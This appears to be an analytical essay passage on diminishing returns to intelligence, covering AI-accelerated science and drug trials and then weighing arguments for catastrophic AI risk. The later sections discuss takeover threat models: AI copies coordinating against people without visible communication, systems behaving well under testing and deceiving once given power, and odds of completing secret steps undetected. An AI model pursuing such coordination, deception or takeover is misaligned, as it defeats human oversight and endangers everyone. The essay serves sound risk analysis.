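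Google's AI co-scientist, a system for proposing hypotheses, did something similar in 2025. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the AI system the question, and within two days it proposed their unpublished answer, that the pieces use the tails of many different viruses. Critics pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces take virus tails. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer were already in print, but scattered.

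Both cases fit Sosin's account. The reasoning was quick because other people had spent years on the experiments, and someone still had to confirm the answer. But the cases also show that connecting known facts can lead to useful discoveries, and nobody knows how many more could be made this way.

Some industries can also get new facts much faster than others. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning small tricks that aren't in any manual. A rival could record everything its workers and machines do, have AI suggest small changes, try them, and repeat. Many changes would fail, but a refinery can learn from its failures much sooner than a company testing a drug. Smith argues that AI could help here even if it were no more intelligent than the workers, because it can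 process so much data so quickly.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei proposes to think about all this as economists think about labour and land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, the marginal returns to intelligence depend on whatever else a job needs. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
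- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can get around, such as the speed of light.

All but the last of these limits can loosen over time. For example, an AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals, or help redesign how companies run trials.

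He then estimates how much biology could speed up with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct experiments. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which happen perhaps once a year. He guesses that the AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but doubts that anyone could get 100 years' worth in one year, because experiments need several rounds and each round takes time.

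Amodei gives three reasons to think that intelligence is what limits these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and the projects often had little money. But successful scientists also get better laboratories and colleagues, which may help them succeed again. His main example of a late discovery is also less clear than he suggests. Researchers first described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but they didn't report until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Finding those matches required virus genomes for comparison, so a lack of data caused part of the delay.

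The tenfold estimate also depends on how major discoveries combine with other work in biology. Suppose they account for half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while nothing else speeds up. If the two halves contribute separately, biology progresses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. But if every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, and each takes half the time, the time per advance falls to 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, and biology progresses about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei gets a larger figure because he thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

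### A ten-year project

The same issue arises within a single project. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for analysis and seven for trials. Instant analysis would cut the total to seven years, a saving of 30 per cent. If intelligence only speeds up the analysis, it cannot save more than that.

But intelligence can also help a company choose which drugs to test. At present, roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. Suppose a company tests one candidate at a time, starts again after each failure, and takes as long over a failure as over a success. On average it needs ten attempts if one candidate in ten works, but only two if half of them do:

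| Candidates that work | Average time to a successful drug with 3 years of analysis per attempt | With instant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 years | 70 years |
| 1 in 2 | 20 years | 14 years |

Faster analysis still saves only 30 per cent, but better choices save 80 per cent. Together they save 86 per cent.

These waits are unrealistically long, because failing drugs often drop out early and companies test many candidates at once. If a company tested ten drugs side by side, it would wait seven years for the results however well it chose them. Choosing better would instead raise the chance that at least one drug works from 65 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

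The seven years may not be fixed either. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a very large study can show that they work at all. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate to 55 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent, it needs about 36 in each group, and a company can recruit that many much faster.

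Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, however well the drug works. Some harms also take years to appear.

Trials can nevertheless be much faster than usual. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But trials of drugs against ageing could take decades if researchers had to wait to see whether people live longer. To shorten them, researchers would need a reliable early sign that a person is ageing more slowly.

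### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Computers have helped chemists design drugs for decades, including many years when research productivity was falling. In his OECD essay, Scannell expected AI to be important for drug chemistry but have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. Chemistry was already getting easier, while the main difficulty was knowing which drugs would help sick people. AI could not easily learn this from the existing data, because much of it was unreliable.

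His forecast predates today's most capable AI systems, but early trial results fit it. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the results of trials, up to the end of 2023, of molecules discovered with AI. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

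Results in 2025 were mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Another company, Recursion, dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising early signs.

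Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib got further, with positive results in large final-stage trials. Its designers used physics simulations and machine learning. But doctors were already using another drug that acts on the same protein, so Takeda knew the protein was a good target. The drug's success is evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but it isn't evidence that they can find out what causes a disease.

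The most informative results will come from second-phase trials of drugs whose targets AI has chosen, because many candidates fail at that stage.

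## What arguments about catastrophic risk need from superintelligence

The arguments that superintelligent AI could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world differ in how intelligent they require the AI to be, so a limit on what intelligence can achieve may defeat one argument but not another. Clinical trials, for example, limit how quickly even a very capable AI could cure diseases. Some people conclude from such limits that AI can't be very dangerous either, because a machine that gains little from being cleverer than us could do little more harm than we can.

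### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let it dominate the world completely. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single effective decision-maker at the top. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that this decision-maker would share our aims.

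The argument for catastrophic risk doesn't require unlimited intelligence, because it depends on one system's advantage over others. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Even if intelligence has a ceiling, one system could dominate by getting close to it long before the others.

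A team would need a very large lead to outcompete the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion led by Katja Grace, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. The team would produce $10 trillion a year, less than a tenth of today's total. With only a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

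Another participant suggested that the team could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a dominant AI company. In his view, a decisive advantage depends mainly on rapid and unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. If the change were slow, others would have time to respond.

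Diminishing returns do weaken this argument. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute raises capability by one equal step, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and one company is a year ahead. That company stays one step ahead however long the race lasts. It would need something like an intelligence explosion to turn its one-year lead into a much bigger one.

A system with a decisive advantage would also have to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it didn't try to conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the restraints on people wouldn't apply to an AI. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would accept any such bet at better than even odds. But this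 is a premise about the AI's goals rather than its intelligence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on partial superiority

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be far ahead of us in nearly every way. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on their book's website, they describe minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. But they don't think a catastrophe requires all of this. They write that strong superiority on "one or two dimensions" may be enough, and that small advantages can compound.

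Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who turned fairly small leads in technology and planning into control over other peoples. A participant in *Superintelligence 7* also cited them, noting that a few hundred men twice conquered a large empire, under Cortés in Mexico and under Pizarro in Peru. Others objected that the Spanish owed much to diseases they had brought by accident and to the many local people who joined them against local rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

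The conquistadors' brains were no better than anyone else's, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Their conquests are therefore good evidence that a group can win without being more intelligent, but little evidence of what greater intelligence would achieve. The Spanish already had steel, horses and ships, and an AI would have to acquire equivalent advantages.

### Many systems at the human level

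Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He contrasts his argument with the standard one, in which an AI has what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as making plans better than any human could imagine. Karnofsky's version has four steps:

1. It takes far more computing power to train an AI than to run it.
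2. The company that trains the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.
4. If a population of that size, with human skills, set out to overpower humanity, it could succeed.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The figure assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Amodei's estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* is lower. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a very capable model will be able to run millions of copies of it.

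*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within a year, or that the workers would be useful outside certain industries. But it finds his conclusion plausible and doesn't think the conclusion depends on such large numbers.

The fourth step is conditional, and Karnofsky leaves the question of whether AI systems would attack us to other essays. He also assumes that they would coordinate. When critics say that different companies' AIs would keep each other in check, he answers that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That is true, but it means his argument depends as much on AIs coordinating as on how many there are.

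The arguments compare as follows:

| Argument | Unlimited intelligence | A large lead in quality | Parity with experts, plus speed and numbers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not needed | One way to get ahead | Could be enough | A lead that opens before rivals can respond |
| Cognitive superpowers | Not needed | Needed | Probably not enough | Opponents who are open to manipulation or surprise |
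| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not needed | Expected, but perhaps not needed | Could be enough | A way to turn ability into control |
| Karnofsky | Not needed | Not needed | Enough | AIs that coordinate against people |
| Godlike power | Needed, or nearly | Not enough | Not enough | Few limits from materials, experiments or chaos |

All of these arguments also require AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. The last row describes a popular idea of superintelligence, and none of the other arguments depends on it.

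### Speed and copies when quality has levelled off

In July 2026, Noah Smith gave three reasons on Noahpinion why machines could greatly increase productivity even if they never think better than the best human experts.

The first is that people can build more machine minds. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but a company can add machine minds by building another data centre. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city.

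The second concerns know-how that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because each employee knows different tricks, often without realising it. AI could collect and test such tricks, as Smith suggests for rare-earth refining.

Smith's third reason is that computers might be able to use his "cloud laws" even though people can't state them.

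He is writing about productivity, but his reasons also bear on risk. The second reason is an obstacle for any AI that turned against people, which would need to run factories without the workers who know how to run them. The obstacle would be smaller if companies had already recorded what their workers do.

Speed is another substitute for quality. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that machines could think 10,000 times as fast as people. Transistors can switch a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If doing the work of one neural signal takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a machine can process a million signals a second. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. The calculation also leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, though they doubt that this would need many more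 than a thousand sequential steps.

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed is much lower, but the difference matters less than it seems. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project about 9 times as fast, and thinking 10,000 times faster only raises that to about 10.

Extra copies bring diminishing returns when they duplicate each other's work. If output grows as the square root of the number of workers, for example, Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would get only about ten times as much done as Amodei's millions, despite being roughly a hundred times as numerous.

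But human teams duplicate work too. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, a million copies that are as skilled as human experts and ten times as fast would produce 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000 times as much as one expert. Matching that would take 100 million human experts, a hundred times as many workers, to make up for thinking a tenth as fast. So speed becomes more valuable when adding workers increases output so little. The copies' advantage shrinks if both teams have to wait for the same experiments.

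### How well groups of agents work together

The square root is only an assumption, and nobody has tested it with a million AI agents. Experiments with small groups suggest that returns can be even worse when all the agents work on the same question.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent agents a group is really worth. If there are *N* agents and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 to 1, the effective size of the group is

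*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can be worth more than 2.

On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty copies of a small model debating each other gave answers no more varied than a single copy's. On mathematical word problems, debating groups levelled off at about 1.8 effective agents. Thirty agents that only rechecked their own answers counted as about 6, and that number was still rising. If the same trend continued, a million such agents would count as fewer than 100. Debate seemed to help mainly by making the agents look at the question again, since showing them answers to unrelated questions often worked about as well.

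These results are limited because most of the models were small and the agents couldn't divide up the work, which is how large numbers of agents should help most. A lack of variety also does no harm when all the agents give the right answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents on longer tasks that involved using tools. A team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones. Adding agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

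However, each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less compute. This is a fair test for a company with a fixed sum to spend, but it understates what copies can add for a developer who can afford to give each one as much compute as the single agent had.

Two other papers report similar limits. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose as agents joined, then fell as they passed on redundant information and conflicting arguments. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents did at least as well as sixteen identical ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing models helped. The advantage of varied agents is a problem for arguments that rely on copying, because a company gets huge numbers of agents cheaply by running the same model many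 times.

The similarity of copies is a weakness in a research team, but it might make them more dangerous by helping them act together without being seen to communicate. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed almost completely before they had any contact. Agreeing on a secret plan is much harder than agreeing on an exam answer, though, so this is only a possibility.

### Capability and power

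Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the danger depends on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and not on intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI leads to catastrophe only if greater capability gives AI systems great power and those systems then escape our control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on a limit to capability. They say that people who fear superintelligence have little hope of preventing AI from gaining great power, and so concentrate on alignment, which means getting powerful systems to act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power that systems receive.

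Many AI safety methods come from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be careful out of self-interest. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market and its less cautious rival Cruise lost its licence.

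"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It compares the risk to that from the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the uncertainty. It is reasonable to distinguish speculative risks from others, but calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small. Before those measurements, the 2 per cent chance was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2 per cent chance of the same disaster.

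Critics reply that people will give AI systems power without waiting for proof that the systems are safe. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI in charge of important decisions, and perhaps of robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish adds that competition between the United States and China will speed this up.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples give this reply some support. They contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act. They also leave out military AI, where governments may feel the strongest pressure to hand over power, so the argument for gradual trust doesn't cover one of the most dangerous cases.

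A system might also behave well in minor jobs and badly once it had real power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, noting that AI can help detect it and that developers can examine a system's internal workings. But a system far more capable than its testers might recognise when they were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control is much easier if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. Their approach is therefore more likely to work if the quality of intelligence levels off near the human level.

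### Small advantages over many contests

Another reply is that a small lead in ability can become a large lead in power. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains how this can happen within a project. If a poor planner uses twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. If large projects have five such layers of planning and work, a team that is twice as good at each layer is 32 times as fast.

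Repeated contests can have a similar effect. A side with a 51 per cent chance of winning each contest has a 58 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests, and about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of 10,001.

A small advantage adds up over many contests only if the losing side keeps competing under the same rules. People who keep losing to a trading program can copy its methods, ban it or stop trading. Repetition also works against the AI if a single failure is fatal. An AI that has to complete 100 secret steps, with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with each, will succeed only 37 per cent of the time. But if AI systems can make 100 separate attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Whether small advantages favour the AI therefore depends heavily on how many failures each side can survive.

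### From diminishing returns to low risk

An article in Persuasion opposing a proposed ban on superintelligence argues that intelligence can't be measured objectively and that self-improvement can't accelerate forever, because "virtually all processes reach a steady state equilibrium". It also disputes that AI systems would develop their own goals, and concludes that the fear of extinction has no realistic basis.

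The point about goals would be a serious objection to every argument in the table if it were correct. The point about steady states isn't enough to show that the risk is low. Every epidemic stops growing eventually, but the influenza of 1918 still killed tens of millions of people. A sceptic who argues from diminishing returns must also assume that improvement will level off before AI systems, in the numbers people run and with the power people give them, could overwhelm us.

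That premise may be true, but diminishing returns don't establish it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, makes the related point that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, even if some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in general.

The *Persuasion* article also suggests that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by designing vaccines quickly or helping to stop an asteroid. But if the returns to intelligence are too small for AI to threaten humanity, we need some reason to think they are large enough for AI to save it. Defence may even face more delays than attack, since a vaccine has to pass trials and reach billions of people, while an attacker doesn't need approval.

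### From no known ceiling to godlike power

The lack of a known ceiling on intelligence doesn't show that a superintelligence would have godlike power. There may be a ceiling that nobody has found, and even if intelligence can grow without limit, it may grow as slowly as the harmonic series.

The inference also needs the premise that enough intelligence can overcome every other shortage. *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that computers are already astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers. Yet this ability gives a pocket calculator no power. A more general mind could do far more with its abilities, but it would still need energy, materials and measurements, and it would face opponents with their own AI systems.

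A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without overcoming all these limits. World domination may require an AI to be safe from every present and future attack, which is much harder than being able to destroy. For example, an AI could start a catastrophic war and perish in it without ever dominating the world.
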